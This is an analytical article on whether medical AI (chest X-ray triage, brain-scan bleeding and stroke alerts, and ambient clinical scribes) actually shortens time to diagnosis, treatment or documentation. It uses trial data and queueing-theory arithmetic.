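The AI marked something abnormal in 503 of the 558 patients, so a failure to flag the cancers does not explain the result. It also marked many other things, and its findings differed from the report on at least one point in 28,261 X-rays (30% of the total). Specialists reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994. The paper's abstract gives this last figure as 6,750, which equals the 4,994 plus the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

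Most findings that needed action were for the family doctor to follow up, but 1,231 X-rays showed a suspected lung cancer or a nodule (a small spot on the lung) that needed a CT. In 53 patients who turned out to have cancer, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the reader had reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, 68 days longer than those whose X-rays the AI and the reader had both judged abnormal.

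If some of those patients could have had a CT straight away, the gain would be far larger than any from reordering the worklist. However, the comparison was not part of the original plan, and cancers that are hard to see would take longer to diagnose anyway. The AI may also have marked something other than the cancer. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases where the reader clearly made a mistake, and plan to examine the group in detail.

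### The interim results

Sixteen months before the final paper, the trial had looked more promising. Carey, in *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, reported interim results that Woznitza presented at a radiology conference in late 2024. They covered 68,647 X-rays and 191 cancers. The median time to CT was significantly shorter with prioritisation, at 27 days compared with 32 without. The article described this as 27% shorter, but the reduction is 16%. Urgent referrals came after 10 days instead of 14. Diagnosis took slightly longer with prioritisation, at 33.5 days compared with 30, but not significantly.

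In the final analysis, the difference in time to CT disappeared and all of these medians were longer. Longer follow-up probably explains much of the increase. In November, the interim data could not yet include the wait of a patient who had an X-ray in October and a CT the following March, so they contained too many short waits. Longer follow-up does not explain why the two arms converged. The early difference may have been chance, or prioritisation may have brought forward some early scans, with the effect then diluted by thousands of later, unrelated ones. The 2024 headline suggested a benefit that the completed trial did not find.

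### Immediate reporting in an earlier trial

There was good reason to hope that faster reports would lead to faster diagnosis. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, a trial without AI at Homerton University Hospital in London. The trial randomised half-day sessions so that a radiographer reported each X-ray either before the patient left the department or within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without.

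The median report time was zero hours in the immediate arm and one hour in the standard arm, yet time to diagnosis differed by 31 days. In LungIMPACT, report times differed by 13 hours, but time to diagnosis hardly differed.

The obvious difference is that staff in the immediate arm of radioX offered a same-day CT to every patient with a suspicious X-ray, and the radiographer could request the scan without going through the family doctor. The patient was still in the building, so nobody had to get in touch with them or arrange another visit. Across both arms, 15 of the 49 patients with cancer had a CT on the day of their X-ray. In LungIMPACT, reports came after 34 hours instead of 47, but most patients had long since gone home in either case.

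RadioX was small, however, and the 31-day difference may overstate the benefit. With only 27 cancers in one arm and 22 in the other, the medians depend on a few patients. A quarter of the patients waited more than 70 days with immediate reporting and more than 78 without it, a much smaller gap. Woznitza and colleagues had also planned to measure time to treatment, but switched to time to diagnosis because the date of diagnosis is easier to define. On the other hand, a neighbouring hospital with the usual pathway also had a median of 63 days, though with only 11 cancers.

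### A 91% reduction in Singapore

A study that measures time only until the report is finished can show much larger gains. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) tested AI at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they read the same images again, with the AI putting urgent ones first and drafting the reports.

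The median time from opening an image to finishing its report fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. Mean turnaround time fell by 91%, from 876 minutes to 82. That drop of about 13 hours is nearly the same as the drop in median report time in LungIMPACT. The percentage is much larger than in LungIMPACT partly because turnaround time started when the radiologist began a reporting session, so it excludes any time the image had already waited. It also excludes everything after the report.

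Faster reading can't explain most of the 13 hours. Each radiologist read about 130 of the X-rays on average, so saving a minute and a half on each would bring even the last report forward by little more than three hours. Putting urgent images first doesn't explain the rest, because it moves other images down the list, yet turnaround fell by about 90% even for normal X-rays. Sridharan and colleagues suggest that assigning images directly to radiologists also cut administrative delays, but acknowledge that they could not separate the causes. The waiting times may not be comparable, because the first round used the hospital's live worklist and the second used a saved set of images. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

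### Reporting times as evidence for a national roll-out

The difference between a faster report and a faster diagnosis matters for public spending. In June 2026, less than three months after the LungIMPACT paper, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced £20 million to bring AI X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029. As evidence, it cited early data that radiologists analysed scans in an average of four days, "compared to eight days for the most complex cases previously". The four days may refer to all cases and the eight only to difficult ones, in which case some of the apparent improvement comes from the difference in cases. Both figures measure the time taken to report a scan, so they don't show whether patients were diagnosed sooner.

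LungIMPACT does not show that this money is wasted, because it tested prioritisation, while the announcement describes the AI mainly as a second pair of eyes for the radiologist. The department also counts people who get the all-clear sooner. More than 99% of the patients in LungIMPACT had no lung cancer diagnosis, and for many of them a normal report would end the pathway. Getting that report 13 hours earlier could spare them 13 hours of worry if the family doctor passes it on promptly.

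Hospitals with slow reporting also have more to gain. According to RAD Magazine's *AI partnership helps speed up lung cancer detection across north-east London* (2026), Barts Health NHS Trust cut the turnaround for its most urgent chest X-rays from 13 days to five after introducing qXR. Saving eight days would noticeably shorten a 46-day pathway. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and the programme has not yet reported whether CT scans and diagnoses also came sooner.

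### AI with a redesigned pathway

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals in this setting should not include worklist prioritisation when they introduce AI for chest X-rays, since it adds cost and complexity without speeding up diagnosis. They suggest that an AI alert could instead prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of follow-up tests.

LungIMPACT did not test this arrangement. The researchers deliberately left the pathway unchanged, because if they had required immediate review only on "on" days, any gain might have come from the new rule rather than the AI. RadioX suggests that immediate review can work without AI if a radiographer reads every X-ray on the spot. In a redesigned pathway, AI might let a hospital do this with fewer staff by selecting which patients should wait for a reader.

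That would require a more selective tool or a less sensitive setting. Among the X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, the AI marked an opacity, an area that looks unusually white, on 19,215. These alone were a fifth of all the X-rays in the trial, and the specialists judged 11,284 of the marks wrong. If every mark led to an immediate review, staff would have to interrupt their work for many patients who did not need a CT.

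Hospitals in Glasgow have tried a version of the redesigned pathway with the same software. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff could telephone patients directly to arrange an urgent CT, instead of leaving this to the family doctor. In interviews, staff said patients who qualified now had a CT within a few days. However, three radiologists said they read more slowly because they had to check the AI's frequent false alarms, and one estimated a drop from 1,500 reports a week to 1,400.

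These are impressions from 16 staff. The study also covers about 87,000 X-rays at nine hospitals, but the University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* lists most of its papers as still being written. The hospitals introduced the software and the direct phone calls together, so even a large improvement would not show how much the AI contributed. To measure that, researchers would need some hospitals to make the calls without the AI.

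## Emergency brain scans: bleeding alerts and stroke alerts

In LungIMPACT, weeks of other steps followed the X-ray report, so getting the report hours earlier made little difference. Emergency patients have much less time. According to *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, half of the deaths from intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, happen within 24 hours, and irreversible damage can happen within the first few hours. A CT scan of the head shows the bleeding, but in a busy hospital the scan may wait in a queue before a radiologist opens it.

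As with chest X-rays, AI triage software flags scans that appear to show an emergency so that a radiologist reads them earlier. The radiologist still reads every scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such product, for strokes, in 2018. By late 2025 it had cleared more than 87, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

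Triage has little effect on reading time. Mansuri, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) compared the year before Emory University introduced a triage tool with the year after in *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents and Attendings Before and After Deployment*. The median time that fully qualified radiologists spent on a head CT fell only from 194 seconds to 183, so a gain of many minutes has to come from shorter waits in the queue.

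### How reordering a queue changes the waits

Suppose one radiologist reads all the scans, and software moves the ones it flags to the front of the queue. When a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist finishes the scan on the screen and then opens the flagged one. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, use standard results from queueing theory for this case. With only two classes of scan, flagged and unflagged, the average waits before reading are:

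W_high = R / (1 − r1)

W_low = R / ((1 − r1)(1 − r))

W_high is the wait for flagged scans and W_low is the wait for the rest. The total load is r, and r1 is the part from flagged scans. R is the mean remaining work in progress, the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the scan on the screen, counted as zero when the radiologist is free.

Both formulas follow from Little's law if flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read on average. A newly flagged scan first waits R for the scan on the screen to be finished, then waits for the flagged scans already in the queue. If flagged scans arrive at a rate of λ1 and each takes s to read, then by Little's law the queue holds λ1 × W_high of them on average, and reading them takes λ1 × s × W_high, or r1 × W_high. So W_high = R + r1 × W_high, which gives the first formula.

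An unflagged scan also waits R for the scan on the screen and r1 × W_high for the flagged scans in the queue. It waits another (r − r1) × W_low for the unflagged scans ahead of it and r1 × W_low for flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. The first two terms add up to W_high and the last two to r × W_low, so W_low = W_high + r × W_low, which gives the second formula.

Suppose that reads take 10 minutes on average, the load is 80% and the software flags 10% of scans. Reading times vary in the same way as the loan officer's review times, so a scan on the screen when another arrives needs 10 more minutes on average. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time, so R is 0.8 × 10, or 8 minutes. Without triage, every scan waits an average of 8 / 0.2, or 40 minutes. With triage, r1 is 0.08, so flagged scans wait an average of 8 / 0.92, or 8.7 minutes, and the rest wait 43.5 minutes.

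The average wait over all scans is still 40 minutes, because a tenth of them wait 8.7 minutes and the rest wait 43.5. Reordering leaves the radiologist with the same amount of work, so every minute saved for flagged patients is added to the waits of the others. Each flagged patient waits 31 minutes less, while each of the others waits only 3.5 minutes longer because there are nine times as many of them.

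The gain depends heavily on the load:

| Load | Wait without triage | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 min | 3.1 min | 4.4 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 8.7 min | 43.5 min |
| 95% | 190 min | 10.5 min | 210 min |

A flagged scan is read about one minute sooner at 30% load and three hours sooner at 95% load, even though the software is equally good in both cases. Flagged scans never wait much longer than it takes to read one scan, so the time saved depends mostly on how long the queue was before.

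### Missed bleeds and false alarms

So far the example has not distinguished between a flagged scan and a scan that shows bleeding. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, another FDA paper, add the software's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of scans with the disease that the software flags. Specificity is the share of scans without the disease that it correctly leaves alone. A patient with the disease then waits, on average:

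W_D = Se × W_high + (1 − Se) × W_low

The paper uses a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89% for the software. If 100 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, the software flags 95 of them and 99 of the other 900, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. Flagged scans make up 19.4% of the total. At 80% load, they wait 9.5 minutes and the others wait 47.3 minutes.

The average wait for patients with a bleed falls from 40 minutes to 11.4. But the five patients whose bleeds the software missed wait 47.3 minutes, about seven minutes longer than they would have without it. An evaluation that covers only correctly flagged scans would miss this delay.

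In the model of Thompson, Levine and colleagues, the radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and returns to the first scan afterwards. Interrupting the current scan increases the average gain for patients with the disease from about 29 minutes to 36, with almost the same error rates and the same load. Some radiologists prefer to finish the current scan first, so the true figure may lie between the two.

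A hospital can also adjust how sensitive the software is. Raising the sensitivity saves more time at first, because the software misses fewer bleeds. Beyond some point, false alarms fill the front of the queue and the time saved shrinks. If the software flagged every scan, the radiologist would again read them in order of arrival.

### Several tools in one queue

Many hospitals check scans for more than one emergency. Suppose the radiologist in the first example adds a second tool, which flags another 10% of scans. Flagged scans then wait 9.5 minutes, and unflagged scans wait 47.6 minutes instead of 43.5. Each tool lengthens the wait for a patient with an urgent condition that neither is designed to detect.

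Mastrianni and colleagues simulated this with three conditions: clots in large brain arteries, subdural bleeds (under the brain's outer covering) and subarachnoid bleeds (in the space around the brain). They added one tool for clots and one for subdural bleeds. Patients with those conditions waited less, while patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited considerably longer. The researchers had ranked subarachnoid bleeds as more urgent than subdural ones for the simulation, so the tools delayed some patients in favour of less urgent cases.

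The delay depends on the number of false alarms. A simpler version used only the clot tool, with 30-minute reads and 80% load. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with clots, patients with subdural bleeds were delayed by less than 15 minutes. When the tool flagged scans much more freely, they were delayed by up to about 50 minutes.

A hospital can reduce some of these conflicts by ranking the conditions, so that a suspected clot goes ahead of a suspected bleed. In the simulations, ranking generally saved more time for the top condition and less for those below it. It made almost no difference for the subarachnoid patients, because no tool flagged them. Ranking also requires hospitals to compare very different scans. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, Bhalla and O'Connor (2021) asked whether a head CT with a bleed should go before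 or after a chest X-ray with both a collapsed lung and pneumonia.

The predictions for several tools come from theory and simulation alone. To check them, a hospital would have to record when each scan in its queue arrived, when a radiologist opened it, and every urgent condition it showed, including those no software looks for.

### What hospitals found with bleeding alerts

One of the largest reported gains comes from Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. For three months, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, had software check head CTs and upgrade "routine" scans to "stat", the most urgent class, if it detected bleeding. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes the result as a reduction in the median time to detection from 512 minutes to 19. However, the study compared upgraded scans with scans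 that stayed in the routine queue, so the difference shows how much faster the urgent queue moved than the routine one. The result applies only to bleeds in patients whose doctors had not asked for an urgent reading.

Between 2017 and 2019, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center tested three ways of delivering the same alerts. The software first showed a pop-up on a side monitor, then marked the scan in the worklist, and finally moved it up the list so that radiologists would read it earlier. The pop-up and the mark had no effect on waiting or turnaround times. Reordering the list cut the wait from about 15.75 minutes to 12.01, according to Stempniak's *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times*.

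The abstract by O'Neill and colleagues gives slightly different numbers for a different comparison. Scans that the AI flagged waited 12.02 minutes, and unflagged scans waited 15.45. Both groups come from the new system, so the difference also includes any delay that reordering caused to the unflagged scans. In the example with 80% load, flagged scans wait 34.8 minutes less than unflagged ones, but only 31.3 minutes less than they would have without triage. This distortion is small when the software flags few scans and grows as it flags more.

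*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage et al., 2024) found no gain from AI triage software at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The study covered 9,954 head CTs in 2021, over two months without the software and a later four months with it. For scans with bleeding, the mean turnaround time was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Radiologists had little room to improve in accuracy, since they were right in 99.5% of cases without the software. With it, they were right in 99.2%.

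The study was prospective, meaning that the researchers planned it before collecting the data, but it was not randomised, so a change in staffing or demand between spring and autumn could have hidden a benefit. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* also notes that the study took place at one centre and that the vendor may have improved the software since.

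Two later studies reported large gains, but reordering cannot explain most of them. *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) studied radiologists who read emergency scans remotely for a network of hospitals. It compared 283 patients from June 2020, before the software was introduced, with 289 from June 2021. Mean report turnaround fell by 26.6 minutes across all patients, and the time until a radiologist assessed the scan fell by 13.7 minutes.

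Only 12% of these patients had a bleed. If the software had only changed the order of reading, the average over all patients would have stayed about the same, as it did in the queueing example. Something must also have shortened the work or reduced the queue. The AI's output may have helped radiologists read faster, but staffing and demand may also have changed between the first and second summers of the pandemic. Among patients with bleeds, the time to assessment fell by 31.4 minutes, but with only about 35 of them in each period, the drop was not statistically significant. Three of the seven authors work for the software's vendor.

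The other study took place at a hospital in Seoul. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025) compared 541 scans from the 35 days before the software arrived with 415 from the weeks after. Mean turnaround for scans with bleeding fell by almost ten hours, from 1,452 minutes to 870. Turnaround for scans without bleeding fell even more, from 2,084 minutes to 1,184, although triage should have made those scans wait slightly longer.

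Radiologists had about a quarter fewer scans to report in the second period, and the first period included Christmas and New Year, when reports may wait longer. The published averages also contain an error. The overall average turnaround before the software is listed as 1,610 minutes, but the averages for the 72 scans with bleeding and the 469 without combine to about 2,000 minutes.

The Seoul study has better evidence on the order of reading. Its software displayed a probability of bleeding next to each scan in the worklist. Before the software arrived, the median scan with bleeding was about seventh in the day's reading order, and afterwards it was first or second, so the radiologists clearly used the scores. However, a typical day had only 12 brain scans. If a radiologist reads them one after another at about three minutes each, the speed measured at Emory, moving up five or six places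 saves less than 20 minutes.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in nearly every feature that affects the result:

| Study | How the alert reached the radiologist | Where the clock stopped | Time with AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbabshirani and colleagues | Scan moved to the urgent queue | Diagnosis | 19 min | 512 min for routine scans |
| O'Neill and colleagues, third phase | Mark used to reorder the worklist | Start of reading | 12.02 min | 15.45 min for unflagged scans |
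| Savage and colleagues | Pop-up outside the worklist | Report | 149.9 min | 147.1 min in earlier months |
| Bani-Sadr and colleagues | AI results available to the reader | Assessment | 31.4 min shorter | The same month a year earlier |
| *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software* | Score in the worklist | Final report | 870 min | 1,452 min in earlier weeks |

The effect of load is clearest in a study of a different emergency, blood clots in the lungs. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, examined 11,252 chest scans from before and after the University of Chicago introduced a triage tool. During working hours, mean turnaround for scans with clots fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. On nights and weekends, the change from 44.8 minutes to 42.0 was not significant.

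The researchers then put the hospital's data into the FDA queueing model. A new scan of any kind arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. With three radiologists and the measured reading times, these rates imply a load of about 95% in working hours and 64% outside them. The model predicted gains of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, reasonably close to the observed 22.2 and 2.8.

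With a fourth radiologist, the model would have predicted almost no gain in working hours. This helps to explain why the same kind of software can succeed in one hospital and fail in another. It also weakens the test of the model, because the prediction matches the data only if three radiologists were available. The timestamps did not show how many there were, and the department said it usually had three or four.

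The queueing example starts with scans being read in order of arrival, but emergency departments already marked their most urgent scans as "stat" before they had AI. An alert adds little for a patient already near the front of the queue. In Texas, the gain was largest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine. Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next* reports that waiting made up more than 90% of turnaround time for those scans and more than 60% for the most urgent ones.

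Medical Xpress (2023) describes the same pattern in another study of lung clots. Reordering cut the average wait from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes and left the reading time at about 26 minutes. During regular hours, waits fell only for scans with routine priority. Triage may therefore be most useful for patients whose doctors did not suspect an emergency, such as inpatients having routine scans.

The way an alert arrives matters because the formulas apply only if the radiologist opens the flagged scan next. A pop-up leaves that decision to a radiologist who is already reading another scan. The pop-up in Texas changed nothing, and the Alabama researchers suspected that theirs, which appeared outside the worklist, might have slowed radiologists down. So a null result with a pop-up is weak evidence against software that reorders the worklist.

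Turnaround times can also miss a benefit if they are measured to the final report. In Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, Jerome Avondo of Aidoc, the vendor of the Alabama software, objected that radiologists often report a bleed verbally at once and finalise the report later. An alert could then bring the conversation forward without changing the recorded turnaround. The objection to the measurement is fair, but it does not show that conversations in Alabama happened sooner. It also applies to the gains in Seoul, where the final report on a bleed still took more than 14 hours with AI, and doctors presumably acted on urgent scans long before that.

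Even the recorded start time can be unreliable. In Chicago, staff manually entered the time each scan ended, while a computer recorded when the report was ready. The researchers had to exclude 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the reports appeared to be ready before the scans ended.

In all five studies of bleeding alerts, the times in the table end at a reading, a diagnosis or a report, so they do not show whether treatment began sooner. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, a review, cites a study of AI prioritisation by Davis and colleagues that also measured patients' length of stay. Report turnaround fell from 67 minutes to 59, and length of stay fell from 471 minutes to 425. A report that comes 8 minutes earlier could occasionally save a patient much more time, for instance by reaching a doctor before a shift ends. But faster reporting is unlikely to explain an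 average saving of 46 minutes, so other changes in the hospital probably contributed.

### Stroke alerts that go to the treatment team

There is better evidence of earlier treatment with alerts for large-vessel occlusions, strokes in which a clot blocks one of the main arteries supplying the brain. Specialists can often remove the clot with a thin tube inserted through another artery, usually in the groin. Normally, the patient first has a CT angiogram, a scan that uses dye to show the arteries. The scan then waits for a radiologist, who reads it and contacts the stroke team. Only then do the specialists look at the images and prepare for the procedure.

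Stroke-alert software analyses the angiogram and notifies the stroke specialists directly. They can look at the images and start preparing while the scan is still in the radiologist's queue, without waiting for the radiologist's call. A person still checks the AI's result before treatment, but that person can now be the specialist who will decide whether to operate.

In a group of patients described in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, the alert cut the time from the angiogram to notifying the team by 22 minutes compared with standard care. The time from hospital arrival to artery puncture, when the procedure begins, fell by 23 minutes. Nearly all the time saved in notifying the team seems to have carried through to treatment, as one would expect if notification was on the critical path.

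That comparison alone can't show that the AI caused the improvement, because a hospital that introduces stroke alerts may reorganise its stroke care at the same time. A stepped-wedge trial published in *JAMA Neurology* in 2023 provides stronger evidence. Hospitals in the trial started using the alerts on random dates, so they couldn't choose to start just as they hired more staff. The trial also found that alerts for large-vessel strokes shortened the time to treatment.

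Even a randomised trial of the whole package may not separate the effect of the AI from that of the messaging. If specialists receive the images on their phones for the first time, some of the gain could come from that access. A hospital could test this by having the technician who performs the scan, instead of the AI, notify the team about every suspected stroke. The specialists would then look at many more scans without clots, and the benefit of the AI would be to spare them most of those interruptions.

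Alerts may help even more when a stroke patient needs to be transferred. Small hospitals can scan the patient but often have to send them to a larger centre to remove the clot. An alert to specialists at the larger centre can prompt them to arrange the transfer before the small hospital has a report. Thompson, Levine and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hassan and colleagues that found shorter transfer times after a network of such hospitals began using AI.

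Thompson, Levine and colleagues use an estimate from earlier trials that for every 15 minutes sooner that stroke treatment starts, about 4 in 100 patients end up with less disability. From this they calculate that saving 40 minutes in the radiologist's queue would help about 11 in 100. They assume that every minute saved in the queue brings treatment forward by a minute. The two stroke figures, 22 minutes and 23, suggest that this can happen when the alert goes to the people who will treat the patient. It would not happen if the only room equipped for the procedure were already in use.

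## Clinical notes and messages: time saved as felt and as logged

US physicians average 2.3 hours of documentation for every 8 hours of patient care (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*). Two kinds of AI tool are meant to reduce clinicians' paperwork: ambient scribes, which record a visit and draft the note, and systems that draft replies to patients' messages. Neither makes the medical decision, so the main time they could save is the clinician's working time.

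### From conversation to signed note

The clinician asks for the patient's consent and starts a recording, usually on a phone. Software transcribes the conversation and turns it into a draft note. In the Stanford emergency department described in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the draft reached the patient's record within minutes after the recording ended. It had four parts: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it, adds anything nobody said aloud and signs the note.

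An AI scribe replaces writing notes with checking them, and clinicians can't safely skip the checking. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians reported that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors. Most were omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

How much time an AI scribe saves depends on how the clinician wrote notes before. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a study by Morey and colleagues that compared an AI scribe with a human one. Physicians spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with the human scribe.

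### The UCLA and Wisconsin trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians from 14 specialties to one of three groups for two months. One group could use the scribe Nabla, another could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the third worked as usual.

The average time spent writing a note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, and by 18 seconds in the group without a scribe, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4. The difference between the groups was 23 seconds, so a hospital that compared only before and after would have overstated the time Nabla saved. The trial's estimate for Nabla was a reduction of 9.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. The estimated reduction for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

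These averages cover all visits, although physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of theirs. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it saved about 78 seconds per visit where they used it. But physicians may have picked visits that suited the tool, so using it in every visit might not save as much time per visit.

The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller, but its clinicians used the scribe much more. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week stepped-wedge trial in which 66 clinicians gained access to Abridge's scribe in three waves. Median use was 71% of notes. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The 23 seconds per note saved at UCLA would add up to less than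 8 minutes a day for a physician who writes 20 notes.

The result for after-hours work is less robust. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives an average reduction of 30 minutes, but a few extreme values strongly influenced that average. The researchers had scaled computer time to an 8-hour workday, so if a clinician with one scheduled hour wrote notes for two hours that evening, those two hours would count as 16. Without the top 3% of observations, the reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant. The reduction in documentation time was more robust, at about 20 minutes without the top 0.5%.

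UW Health announced in its press release *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* that the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day, about 8 minutes more than the trial found. UW Health may have confused two measures, since 30 minutes was the first estimate for after-hours work.

### Five hospital systems

In the largest study, which was observational, Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five US academic centres with 6,772 who did not. They estimated how much more adopters' time changed than non-adopters' did. The results below are per 8 hours of scheduled patient care, except for the number of visits.

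| Measure | All adopters | Used the scribe in at least half of visits | Other adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | −16.0 min | −27.3 min | −9.8 min |
| All time in the health record | −13.4 min | −21.3 min | −9.1 min |
| Record work outside scheduled hours | −3.1 min (not significant) | −5.5 min (not significant) | −1.9 min (not significant) |
| Visits per week | +0.49 | +1.02 | +0.20 (not significant) |

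An adopter might not notice a gain of 16 minutes, because in the unadjusted averages adopters' documentation time fell by only about 7 minutes, while it rose by about 7 minutes for the others. These averages understate the change somewhat, since they include months before some adopters had the tool. But much of the estimated saving depends on assuming that adopters' documentation time would also have risen without it.

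The extra visits are also relative to the other clinicians. Weekly visits fell in both groups, but by less among adopters. Adopters went from 28.2 visits a week to 26.8, and the other clinicians from 26.3 to 24.5.

Some news reports changed the units. The headline of 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* (2026) reports the saving as 16 minutes "per encounter". For a doctor who sees 16 patients in 8 hours, the saving would be one minute per encounter. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* at one point reports the additional half visit per week as half a visit per day.

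### Light and heavy users

Time savings varied widely around the 16-minute average. Only 32% of adopters were known to use the scribe in at least half of their visits, and their documentation time fell by nearly three times as much as other adopters' did. Documentation time fell by 27 minutes in primary care but by only 7 in surgery. Trainee doctors saved 94 minutes, but only 37 of the adopters were trainees.

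Use can be even more concentrated. The emergency-medicine review cites a study by Preiksaitis and colleagues in which the top 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with a scribe. Documentation took 2 minutes 45 seconds for visits with a scribe and 3 minutes 50 seconds for visits without one. But physicians tended to use the scribe for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter, and those notes may be quicker to write even without one.

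Pushing light users to use the scribe more could help if they lack training, but some may have tried it and found that it did not suit their work. A hospital could test this by randomly offering extra training to some light users and comparing their documentation time with that of the rest.

Averages also hide changes over time. I.M. Matters (2025), a publication for internal-medicine physicians, reports on 66 primary care clinicians who volunteered for a scribe programme. Their after-hours work was 32% above its earlier level on day 10 and 42% below it by day 50. An evaluation in the second week would have found that the tool increased after-hours work. The volunteers were only 36% of eligible clinicians and had more patients than average, so other clinicians may not see the same later gains.

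The choice of product seems to matter less than how people use it. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke University try two scribes in random order. One saved about 3 minutes more a day than the other, and after-hours work hardly differed between them.

### Time saved as clinicians feel it

Clinicians' own estimates of the time saved vary widely. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one physician reported saving 15 minutes a day and another about two hours a week, while a third called the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated." A doctor quoted in OrthoAtlanta's *Note-Taking AI Reduces Doctor Burnout* reported gaining an hour a day, but another said the scribe added one to two hours of note writing.

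Surveys tend to suggest larger savings than computer logs, especially for evening work. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* describes a survey of volunteers in six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The volunteers reported 0.90 hours less after-hours documentation, according to HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout*. The logs in the five-centre study showed a reduction of 3 minutes per 8 scheduled hours, which could be due to chance.

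These were different clinicians, and the survey had no comparison group, so the gap does not measure how far people misjudge their time. Volunteers may already have been working unusually long evenings. Comparing impressions and logs for the same people is more informative. In interviews, ten clinicians from the Wisconsin trial described after-hours work as "rare" once they had the scribe, while the trial's logs showed only the uncertain reduction of 11 minutes. This comparison is also limited, because the interviews covered 15% of the participants and most of those interviewed were very positive about the tool.

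*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used both surveys and logs at Sutter Health in California. Logged time in notes per appointment fell, and clinicians reported less mental effort. Unlike in METR's first trial with software developers, impressions and logs both indicated that the tool helped, though they might have differed on how many minutes it saved.

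The logs can also overstate the saving if their idle cut-offs miss silent reading. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, avoided this problem by using observers. Their study in Singapore covered nine clinicians and 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 without. This 15% reduction is close to the results from logs, so missed reading time probably does not account for the whole saving.

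The gap may exist partly because a minute of checking feels shorter than a minute of writing. A doctor in the OrthoAtlanta article called editing "somewhat mindless work", whereas writing a note from scratch hours after the visit took more thought. Such a doctor could feel much less burdened after saving only a few minutes.

### Advertised savings

In its coverage of the five-centre study, TechTarget notes claims that the saving is about an hour a day. That is almost four times the average reduction in documentation time and more than twice the reduction among heavy users.

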